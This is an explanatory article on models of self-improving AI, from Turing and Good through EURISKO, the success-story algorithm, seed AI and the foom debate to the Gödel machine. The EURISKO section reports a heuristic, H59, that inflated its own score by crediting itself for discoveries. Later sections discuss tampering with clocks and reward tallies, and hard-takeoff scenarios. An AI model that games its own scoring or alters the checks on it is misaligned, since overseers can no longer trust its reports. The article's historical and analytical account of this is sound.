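# Seed AI and Gödel Machines: Models of Self-Improving Systems

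## Self-improving programs before 2000

A self-improving program alters its own code or settings to perform better. Researchers have proposed such programs since the first years of electronic computing, partly because a machine that could learn and redesign itself would spare people from writing an intelligent program by hand. The two best-known proposals came later. Seed AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an initial AI that can understand its own design and repeatedly improve it. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Both draw on a few ideas from computing, decision theory and logic, and both had precursors in the half-century before 2000.

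### What a program can change about itself

A computer stores a program as a string of bits, in the same kind of memory as the program's data. A program can therefore read, copy or replace its own code unless someone has prevented it.

A program can rewrite its own code without improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that some computer viruses rewrite their code only to escape detection and leave the underlying algorithm unchanged. The effect of a change depends largely on which part of the program changes. A program that plans delivery routes, for example, may change its answers, or the parameters behind them, such as the time it allows for crossing a bridge at rush hour. It may change its problem-solving method, say by replacing a random search with one that starts with the most distant addresses. Or it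 may change the procedure by which it finds and tests new methods, so that it finds the next good method sooner.

Changes to that improvement procedure make recursive self-improvement possible, in which each gain also raises the system's ability to make further gains. According to Yampolskiy, a system that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify, but one that only bought more memory would not, because it would run better without getting better at improving itself.

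Applying a program to itself does not guarantee a long run of gains. Yampolskiy describes an optimiser, a program that makes source code faster, running on its own source code. For example, the first pass might yield a 20% speed-up and the second 3%, with the gains reaching zero after a few more passes. The gains generally run out because a faster optimiser still applies the same techniques.

### Utility and acceptance rules

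Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the measure used. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which the system tries to maximize. When the outcome is uncertain, the system usually maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rewrite has a 90% chance of saving 10 seconds per task and a 10% chance of adding 60. If utility is the number of seconds saved, the rewrite's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, against 0 for leaving the code alone, so the rewrite is the better choice by this measure. A designer who cared about the worst case would reject it. In many of the systems that follow, utility comes from rewards, which are numbers the program receives from its environment, and the aim is to maximize their sum.

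An acceptance rule determines whether a program keeps a proposed change to itself. The rule can rely on a mathematical proof, a score on a set of tests, a measured rate of reward, or a person's opinion. It is separate from the utility function, so a change can satisfy the rule without increasing utility. For example, a test score may be a poor measure of what the designer wanted, and a program may raise its score without improving in any other way.

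The newest self-improving systems depend on a foundation model and a scaffold. A foundation model is a large pretrained model, such as a language model, on which developers build an agent. Its abilities are stored in billions of numerical weights set by training. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model: the prompts, the tools it can call, the memory, and the control flow that determines what happens next. An agent can edit its scaffold like any other text file, but changing the weights takes more training.

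### Proofs, their limits, and hidden constants

A formal system consists of a precise language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. Checking a proof needs no insight, so a computer can do it, which makes proof look attractive as an acceptance rule.

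A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems that limit what formal systems can prove. The first, in its modern form, is that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its own language. Gödel numbered the formulas and proofs so that statements about whole numbers could also be read as statements about provability. He used this coding to construct a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". A sound system proves only true statements. If it proved G, then G would be false, so G has no proof in the system and is therefore true.

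The second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. It also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem limits any program that accepts only proven changes. Schmidhuber (2003) concedes in *Gödel Machines* that such a machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. The second theorem matters when a program has to judge another program that relies on the same axioms, because the first program cannot prove that those axioms are free of contradiction.

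Computer scientists write O(n) or O(n²) to describe how fast a program's running time grows with the size n of its input, ignoring constant factors. Suppose program A takes 1,000,000 × n steps and program B takes n² steps. A is O(n) and B is O(n²), so A has the better order of growth. But on an input of size 1,000, A needs a billion steps and B only a million. A is faster only when n exceeds a million. An algorithm can therefore be optimal in the O() sense but too slow to be useful on any problem that anyone will ever give it.

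### Turing's child machine and Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing (1950) wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at this rate about sixty people working for fifty years might write a program able to hold its own in conversation, if they threw nothing away. This estimate led him to machine learning, and he suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates that bringing up such a machine would cost less than 1% as much as programming the adult directly.

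Turing expected the first child machine to be poor. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The child machine's structure stood for hereditary material, changes to it stood for mutations, and the experimenter's judgment about which changes to keep stood for natural selection. Turing thought this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it.

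Turing proposed that a machine would learn during its lifetime partly through rewards and punishments, with a reward making the events just before it more likely to recur. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a symbolic language too, including rules about how to reason, such as not using a slower method after a quicker one has been proved. He allowed that the machine might arrive at some such rules by itself, which would change its methods as well as its answers. He taught one such machine "a few things", but considered his teaching procedure too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

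Turing also asked how a learning machine's rules of operation can change if they describe how it will react to any possible history. He answered that those rules stay fixed and that learning alters only lesser rules, which are valid only for a time. The fixed rules govern how the lesser ones change. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. The same question applies to every later design, and the answers differ mainly in how much of the system stays fixed.

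In the same paper Turing compared minds to atomic piles. In most minds, an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, and the chain of ideas dies out. In a "supercritical" mind, one idea leads to another until a whole theory results, and Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good gave this idea its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so, as Yampolskiy quotes him, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

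Good's argument depends mostly on a premise about rates. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers, who restated the argument as a proof by induction, made explicit the premise that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Without this premise, the conclusion fails. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before, then every machine designs a better successor but none reaches 120. Hall adds that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to build its superior. Good's argument also gives no mechanism, and attempts to supply one began with much simpler programs.

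### EURISKO

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, planned to study self-improvement, among other topics. The most ambitious attempt of the following decades was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. It developed from his earlier program AM, which explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and arrived at concepts such as prime numbers. AM's heuristics were fixed. When its discoveries dwindled, Lenat concluded that it needed new heuristics for the new areas it had opened, so he set out to write a program that could discover heuristics too.

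Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program in which a heuristic is a data record with the same form as any other concept. Each record has named slots for properties such as the conditions under which a rule applies, the actions it takes, and its "worth", a score that rises or falls with the rule's performance. Heuristics could therefore operate on other heuristics, which let the program change, on a small scale, how it improved. In one run, a rule that recommended generalising successful operators led EURISKO to replace an AND with an OR in the conditions of a heuristic called H12. The altered rule's conditions were met far more often, but it was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, never to replace AND with OR in a condition, stayed in the system permanently.

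EURISKO's heuristics could also add new types of slot and, in some cases, edit the program's own functions. Lenat had also represented the main control loop as data so that the program could rewrite it, but every attempt to do so produced bugs.

EURISKO's best-known results came from a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under about a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Most entrants in 1981 brought about twenty large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Some of its advantages came from loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, which left enough crew after one hit.

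Lenat acknowledged his own part in this, giving himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. He entered 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied a reasonable starting fleet. The program then ran for 1,300 hours of machine time. Roughly every twelve hours he reviewed the output, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. A person was still part of the acceptance rule, much as in Turing's scheme.

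The built-in part of that rule could be manipulated. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated, H59, rose to almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early case of a self-modifying system raising its score without doing better work. Such manipulation was hard to block because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards in it. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

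Lenat attributed the program's difficulties to representation. AM had made small edits to short definitions in the programming language LISP, and because LISP suits mathematics, a small edit to a useful concept often produced another useful concept. The same kind of edits to heuristics, some of which were more than a page of code long, almost always produced useless results. Lenat then split the heuristics into many slots and cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. This raised the rate of useful results, but it depended on a vocabulary that somebody had to keep extending. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also report that learning new heuristics was much harder than expected.

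Ken Haase reached a related diagnosis in *Discovery Systems* (1987) by rebuilding much of AM and EURISKO at MIT. He argued that a discovery program stalls when its new concepts cannot serve as input to the process that made them. The AM heuristic that led to the concept of number worked just once, because it handled only a few kinds of list structure and the concept it produced had none of the structure it required. An article on the discussion forum LessWrong attributes EURISKO's limits to the many concepts and starting heuristics that each new domain required. According to the article, this requirement led to Lenat's next project, Cyc, a vast database of common-sense knowledge.

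By the time Hall wrote, critics called the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", and they usually cited AM and EURISKO as examples. Hall accepted that the experimental record favoured the critics but doubted that it settled the general question, since the scientific community seems to keep extending what it can learn. Lenat kept EURISKO's source code to himself, so outsiders had little beyond his papers. According to the web page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, enthusiasts found the code in a Stanford archive in November 2023, and one of them has since run it almost unchanged. This makes independent study possible, though running the program falls far short of reproducing its tournament wins.

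### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his co-workers tried a simpler rule for accepting changes, the success-story algorithm. It applies to a learner that runs once, without resets, and receives rewards along the way. The learner can change its own behaviour, including how it makes later changes. The algorithm keeps or removes these changes based on reward alone, without anyone inspecting them.

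At certain moments, the algorithm works out how much reward per step the learner has collected over its whole life, and how much since each surviving change. These rates must rise from one change to the next. Write R(t) for the total reward up to step t, and suppose two changes survive, made at steps a and b, with a earlier than b. The condition is then

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(a))/(t − a) < (R(t) − R(b))/(t − b).

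If the condition fails, the algorithm restores the settings it saved before the most recent change and checks again. It keeps undoing changes this way until the condition holds or no changes remain.

Suppose that after 100 steps the learner has earned a total reward of 20, or 0.20 per step. It made one change at step 40, when its total was 6. Since then it has earned 14 in 60 steps, or about 0.23 per step. This is higher than 0.20, so the algorithm keeps the change. The learner made a second change at step 80, when its total was 17, and has since earned 3 in 20 steps, or 0.15 per step. This is lower than the 0.23 per step earned since the first change, so the algorithm undoes the second change.

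A change that has been kept so far can still be removed later. If rewards then fall off, so that the total at step 200 is only 30, the lifetime rate is 0.15. The rate since step 40 is 24/160, also 0.15. The older change is removed too, because it no longer beats the average.

Because each rate is measured up to the present, a change gets credit for everything that came after it, including later changes that it helped bring about. A change that brings little reward by itself can therefore survive if it leads to better learning, so the rule applies to the improvement procedure as well as the answers. But the rule can also mistake a useless change for a success if the change happens to precede a run of easy rewards, at least until the run ends. The learner must not be able to alter the clock, the tally of rewards or the undo procedure, for the reason Lenat had already learned from H59. The learner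 also has to keep each change for a while before the rewards can count against it. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine avoids this trial period by requiring a proof before it makes a change.

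## Yudkowsky's seed AI, 2000–2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a program that would improve itself by understanding its own design, whereas the success-story algorithm keeps or undoes a change without analysing what the change does. His *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (1998), a half-finished draft that he posted to a mailing list, already had a chapter called "Seed AIs". He developed the idea in a web document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which was online by August 2001, and then in a long book chapter. The chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), defines a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement.

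### What the seed must contain

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would be useful only once a program had some general intelligence, and he gave most of the chapter to that prerequisite. He did not use "seed" to mean a small, unintelligent program that becomes intelligent by editing itself, though the word suggests one. In his view, earlier AI projects had failed because each looked for a single principle behind intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing, much as physicists look for a unifying equation. He described a mind as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, and he expected a mind without one of its main parts to fail completely, as an animal dies without a heart.

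The seed therefore needs all its main parts at the start, though each can be crude. Yudkowsky expected the first working version to be a complete but very stupid mind that could then help build the rest of itself. Evolution, by contrast, produced very complex animals long before it produced general intelligence.

He also expected a designer to make changes that evolution cannot. The genetic code maps 64 codons, or three-letter stretches of DNA, to 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so some codons are redundant. Giving a spare codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins. But it would ruin almost everything that relies on the old code, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes, and an AI that understood its own design could too.

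The chapter divides a mind into five levels of organisation, each built on the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Code is the program and its data. A sensory modality, such as vision, detects features in its input and also holds mental imagery, the pictures a mind forms of things that are not in front of it. A concept picks out something that many experiences share, such as the number three. A thought combines concepts into a structure, roughly as a sentence combines words, and changes the mental imagery. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts, such as one that produces a plan.

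In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) sketched how programmers might build the upper levels. They would first write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, so that the AI could recognise three balls, recall an example and apply the concept to an image. They would then delete the concept and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful, to see whether the AI formed it again. Forming the concept "number" without help would come much later, and he expected it to be extremely difficult. The first thoughts would be "choreographed", meaning the programmers would pick a thought in advance and debug the general machinery until it produced that thought. He guessed that an AI with a few concepts and some partly preset thoughts could learn tic-tac-toe.

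Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI to have a sense that people lack, a modality for code. He compared human programmers to blind painters who place one pixel at a time. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes this modality as working like the visual cortex, noticing small features of a program first and larger ones later. The AI's higher levels would still have to turn goals into designs. He thought an AI with this sense might program better than a human before it matched human intelligence in general.

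His other reasons for expecting this included a computer's speed at long sequences of simple steps and its immunity to boredom. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* disputes the point about boredom, arguing that almost any intelligent mind will be able to get bored, because a mind with dull, repetitive work will build a machine or form a habit to do it instead.

The plan had two more parts outside the five levels. Heuristics that improved other heuristics, as in EURISKO, would run in the background from early on. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) dealt separately with the seed's goals.

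### Why access to source code is not enough

A program can read and rewrite its own code without knowing what any of it is for. Yudkowsky described four stages of understanding to show how much that knowledge matters. At the lowest stage, the AI works like an optimising compiler, making the code faster without changing the algorithm.

At the next stage, the AI knows the purpose of a piece of code. For example, a stack is a store from which the last item in is the first to come out. A programmer can build one as an array, which keeps the items side by side in memory, or as a linked list, in which each item records where to find the next. An AI that understood that both serve the same purpose could replace one with the other wherever it helped. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought no existing AI could work out that shared purpose for itself.

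An AI at the third stage can connect an algorithm to a simple measure of its own thinking, such as how fast it recalls a concept and how useful the concept is. It can then invent and test new algorithms, though these may be worse than what the programmers wrote. At the highest stage, it understands how code gives rise to thinking and how thinking adds up to intelligence, so it can add a new mental process that fits the rest of the system. Yudkowsky called this ability to follow a design across levels "holonic" understanding. He thought an AI without significant intelligence would stay at the compiler stage permanently.

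Yampolskiy notes that humans similarly have access to their source code, in the form of DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

### One cycle of self-improvement

Yudkowsky's description of self-improvement implies an order of events, though he did not write the process out as an algorithm. The order is easiest to follow with a small component, here a routine that recalls concepts from memory.

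1. The AI observes itself. It records when it uses the routine and what happens next, until it can predict, for instance, that recall will be slow when many concepts are alike.
2. The programmers give it a target. A weak AI can understand only small parts of any complex system, so they choose a small component with a clear measure of performance. In this case the measure is the time per recall.
3. The AI studies the routine through its code modality and works out another way to do the same job.
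4. It tests the new routine against the old one and installs whichever scores better.
5. If it installs its own version, the AI has become partly the cause of its own recall. Faster recall may make it a slightly better programmer, in which case it can return to the routine, or to others that it could not improve before.

The last step makes the process recursive, but Yudkowsky did not expect it to achieve much early in the AI's development. An AI that has rewritten only a few small components gets a small second round of gains and perhaps no third. He expected the programmers to do nearly all the work at this stage. Later the AI might take over a large share of it, while the important ideas still came from people. Later still, the AI and the programmers would make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers would be better at it. Yudkowsky reserved the term "hard takeoff" for a stage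 beyond these, when an AI needs no significant further human input and keeps improving until it is well past human intelligence.

Yudkowsky specified what a mind needs before the cycle can start, who supplies the early measures, and how understanding should grow, but he didn't describe most of the mechanisms. In *Milestones for GISAI* he admitted to leaving out how the AI forms and retrieves memories, how its senses work, and how it tells facts from hypothetical cases and goals.

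The account of seed AI also lacks a general rule for accepting changes. Time per recall is easy to compare, but a change to how the AI forms concepts might help with some tasks and harm others, over a period too long for a quick test. In that case, the third and fourth steps can't determine whether to accept the change.

No one built a seed AI from the design. When a correspondent asked whether he had started, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that he first had to make sure the Internet could run it and the programming community could code it. The wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, lists the Singularity Institute among the organisations pursuing the goal, and adds that no seed AI is known to exist. An editor later marked LessWrong's *Seed AI* page as out of date because it still described the institute as trying to build one.

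### An optimiser that optimises itself

Ordinary learning can also accelerate, since a person who knows some mathematics can learn more of it faster. The case that seed AI is more than fast learning depends on Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an unchanging process acts on a growing stock of material. In human culture, for example, each discovery makes others easier and knowledge has grown exponentially, but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, additions to the stock also improve the process that makes them. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that worked this way.

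Yudkowsky did not infer from this that growth would be fast. A seed AI starts out much less intelligent than a person, so the growth of human culture gives no minimum for its early progress. It gives no maximum for the later stages either.

By 2008 he was defending a bolder claim, that an AI might improve itself so quickly that a single project overtook the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and the two argued that autumn and winter in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

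Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Companies use tools to make other tools, and sometimes a group of tools improve one another in a loop. UberTool plans to find an especially good loop, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

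Hanson's real-world comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people in computing had thought of them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it much better even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some key insight. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would be exempt.

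Yudkowsky replied by pointing to what he called "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools changed how his team worked but not the brains that designed the next tool. Yudkowsky thought this largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should build on past gains any better than human teams with tools.

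They also disagreed about whether a mind's abilities come mostly from its architecture, the general design by which it learns and reasons, or from its content, the facts and skills it has acquired. Hanson sided with Lenat, whose Cyc project rested on the view that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge. If content accounts for most of what a mind can do, a seed AI gains little by redesigning how it learns, because it still has to acquire the content, and much of that comes from people or from trying things in the world.

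The earlier chapter contains a reply. Yudkowsky wrote there that people could accumulate all that cultural content only because the architecture of their brains had changed first. This is a good reason to think that architecture matters at some point, but we can't tell from it whether further changes, made by an AI that already learns about as well as a person, would matter as much.

Engelbart's record is evidence about people with better tools, and only indirectly about a program that changes its own reasoning. But Yudkowsky could not point to a working example of strong self-improvement, and Hanson's point about communities does not depend on who does the designing. Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be partly right, since AIs might improve one another quickly across a whole economy without any one project getting far ahead. Yampolskiy reports a similar suggestion from Hall, that an AI would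 do better to earn money and buy improved hardware and software than to compete with a company like Intel at improving them.

### How large is the next gain?

In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. A simple series shows why, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured in a real system.

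Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to an AI's ability, and every later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. Their total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 but never passes it, even though every round makes the AI better. If r is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, growing without limit, and the total is about 159 after ten rounds and about 11,600 after fifty. The AI improves at a constant 10 points a round only if r is exactly 1.

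In a real system, r may change. It may fall because the easiest gains are found first, or rise because a breakthrough opens up many new ones. For Yampolskiy's hypothetical optimiser, r was 3/20, or 0.15, between the first two passes over its own code and fell to zero a few passes later. Yampolskiy also reports that Yudkowsky later named three possible trajectories, from least to most steep, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", and considered the case in which returns grow only as the logarithm of what the AI reinvests.

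Measuring r would require several rounds of self-improvement, because one round gives only the first gain. It would also require a scale on which 10 points mean the same at the top as at the bottom. On a test marked out of 100, a program that goes from 50 to 80 and then to 95 appears to have an r of 0.5. Measured by the proportion of errors removed, the same program appears to accelerate, because it cuts its errors by 60% (from 50 to 20) and then by 75% (from 20 to 5). Yampolskiy leaves open whether to count gains in absolute terms or as a percentage of the system's current intelligence.

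The experimenter would then have to separate the AI's contribution from those of its programmers and hardware. If programmers add new ideas between rounds, or the AI gets more computing power, the next gain may be larger even though the AI is no better at improving itself. The length of each round matters too. If r is 1.1 but each round takes twice as long as the last, an AI that gains 10 points in the first month gains 11 over the next two months and 12.1 over the following four. Its progress per month falls from 10 points to 5.5 and then to about 3.

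After three rounds, the total is 24.4 points if r is 0.8 and 33.1 if r is 1.1. If the tests are noisy, an experimenter with such a short record might not be able to tell which series a system is following.

### Hall on the "bootstrap fallacy"

The critics who spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy" held, in effect, that every such loop eventually stops producing improvements. Hall asked whether there might be a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program.

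He treated this question separately from speed. He projected that, ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware progress would let the same software run 1,000 times as fast as a person at the same cost. It could then take a college course in ten minutes, but it might still be able to learn only what a person could eventually learn.

Hall considered evidence against universality from animals and earlier AI. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. AI systems that learned from experience could learn only within a predefined area, and those with a wider range got it from programmers. A more theoretical objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others. A learner with a strong bias learns quickly where the bias fits and poorly elsewhere, while a weak bias makes learning too slow for sizeable problems.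 This argument implies that any learner fast enough to be useful has a limited range.

Hall answered with examples of similar processes that did not run out. Evolution also searches among variations and builds on what it finds, and by the critics' reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Living cells reproduce themselves although no factory can, so engineers' failure to build something does not prove it impossible. He also cited Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that provably finds any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there is no known barrier to better and better approximations. He called this result only suggestive.

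He found the argument from the scientific community most convincing. The community keeps learning even though individual scientists forget, die and get stuck in their ways, and if engineers can build one AI at the level of a human scientist, they can build a community of them. He thought this argument also answered the objection about bias. One person may keep the wrong assumptions for a lifetime, but a community tries many sets of assumptions, and a dissenter such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, can turn out to be right.

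Hall concluded that universality is possible and that science is at least one example. He also concluded that a takeoff would be slower than others had feared, because it would need many AIs at the level of research scientists. A single AI of average human intelligence, even running at high speed, might just get a lot of work done.

Science is weaker evidence for seed AI than Hall's conclusion suggests. In Yudkowsky's terms it is a weak form of self-improvement, because scientists' knowledge and instruments improve while their brains stay much the same. It also constantly takes in new observations. Science counts against the critics because it shows that a learning process can continue for centuries without stalling, but it does not show what happens when the learner redesigns itself. If anything, it favours Hanson, who also thought that improvement came from large communities.

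One of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff now looks weak. He predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI. Scientific American has since described language-model programs, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, that write and update software on their own for an hour or more.

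### Yampolskiy's survey of limits

Yampolskiy collected the arguments against recursive self-improvement in 2015, when he knew of no working example. Some of these arguments concern limits on what any computer can do. The speed of light and other physical constants limit computation, and some problems have no algorithm that solves them. Other problems, such as checkers, have already been solved, and a program that plays perfectly cannot get better. Yampolskiy accepted that these limits are probably very far away, and a system that stopped at one of them would still look superintelligent to us.

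He also offered a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but it works only if we ignore how long a program takes to solve a problem. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. But a program might need a thousand years to solve a problem by trying every possibility, and only a day to write a second program that solves it in an hour. By the proof's definition the first program gained nothing, even though writing the second cut the time to an answer from a thousand years to just over a day.

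A result by Mahoney, which Yampolskiy summarises, is more careful but has a similar gap. Mahoney considered a series of programs in which each program writes the next with no outside input. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can reproduce the nth program by running the series, so the nth program contains little information beyond the first program and n itself. The added information grows only as the logarithm of n, so a million rewrites add roughly 20 bits. This severely limits what a closed system can learn. The limit does not apply to a system that reads, experiments or talks to people, and it does not rule out large gains in speed, since a much faster program may contain almost no new information.

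The simplest program capable of self-improvement may also be too complex for the program itself to understand, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. Growth could make this worse if each gain in ability adds more complexity than the program can keep up with. Yudkowsky's plan avoids part of the problem because the AI begins with small components and does not need to understand all of itself at once. But his highest stage of understanding still requires the AI to grasp how the whole system produces intelligence.

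Diminishing returns may matter less than they seem to. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, accepts that returns diminish in hardware, learning, code and goals, but argues that small gains in all of them could still combine into a mild form of superintelligence, even without recursion.

The difficulties with testing are harder to avoid. Yampolskiy points out that most changes improve some abilities and harm others, and asks how to rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. A self-improving AI would also have to test for intelligence above its own, which nobody knows how to do. Tests also miss errors that do no harm at first, and these can accumulate across versions until the program fails or, worse, misjudges its successors. A proof can cover every case its axioms describe, including those nobody thought to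 test.

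## How the Gödel machine works, 2003–2006

A Gödel machine works on its task with ordinary software while it searches for a proof that a rewrite would be useful. Schmidhuber, who worked at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, published the design in September 2003 and revised it until December 2006.

The Gödel machine has a general rule for accepting changes, which Yudkowsky's account of seed AI lacked. It also needs less intelligence at the start, since it can begin with almost any problem solver if it also has a proof searcher and axioms that describe the machine itself. The name refers to Gödel's coding of proofs as numbers. In a Gödel machine, statements about bits in storage are likewise statements about the program doing the proving.

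### Storage, hardware and initial software

The machine's life consists of steps, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T, the last one. The designer may or may not know T in advance. The contents of the machine's storage at step t form a string of bits, the state s(t). Env(t) stands for the state of the environment, which is everything outside the machine that can affect it. At each step the hardware applies a fixed rule F:

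s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

For a modern processor, F describes how one instruction changes the storage. According to Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, the text of a lecture by Schmidhuber, any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software. The software does not expand what the computer can compute.

Some parts of the machine's state have names. The variable *time* holds the number of the current step, x holds the latest input from the environment, and y holds the output, such as a control signal for a robot. The software itself is p. Three more variables, *switchprog*, *switchbit* and *proof*, are used by the self-rewriting mechanism. Programs can in principle write to all of these except *time* and x, which only the hardware and the environment can set. A machine that could turn back its clock would appear to have more of its life left than it really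 had. The success-story algorithm needed a protected clock for a similar reason.

The initial software, p(1), has two main parts, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver, e(1), reads inputs and computes outputs, and it can be any existing algorithm, including a poor one. The proof searcher runs programs called proof techniques, which output proofs. p(1) gives each part a fixed share of the machine's time, so the machine keeps working on its task during the search.

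Listing proofs, shortest first, takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the searcher tests programs that write proofs instead. A short program with a loop can write a very long proof.

A proof technique can read any part of the storage, including the code of the searcher running it. It can write only to a scratch area and, through a few special instructions, to the three variables of the rewriting mechanism. The searcher clears the scratch area and the proof before each new test, so a useless technique does no damage. EURISKO had no such separation, so the heuristic H59 could raise its own worth.

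*switchprog* holds the candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. Once it runs, it can overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and everything else that isn't part of the hardware. Schmidhuber therefore describes the machine as having no unmodifiable software. The exception is when an ordinary computer simulates the machine's hardware, because the Gödel machine cannot change the simulation software.

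### The utility function

Schmidhuber allows any utility function that a designer can write down precisely, and his standard example is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t. The sum runs from the current step, *time*, to T. The letter μ stands for a probability distribution over the ways the environment might behave, and E_μ is the expected value, or average, under that distribution. The vertical bar means "given", so the average is conditional on the present state of the machine and its environment.

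Suppose the machine is at step 8, and its rewards at steps 8, 9 and 10 will be 2, 0 and 5 if it survives that long. If it is certain to last through step 10, u is 7. If it is equally likely to last through step 10 or to end right after step 8, u is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. Rewards from before step 8 do not count, whereas the success-story algorithm judged changes only by past rewards.

Because T can depend on what the machine does, actions that prolong its life can raise u. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to how long it lasts, up to 100 years.

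A designer can also express ordinary computing problems in this form. To have the machine settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the designer could set the reward at 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to produce and verify a proof or disproof. Other utility functions could prioritise worst-case performance over average performance, or reward per unit of time over total reward.

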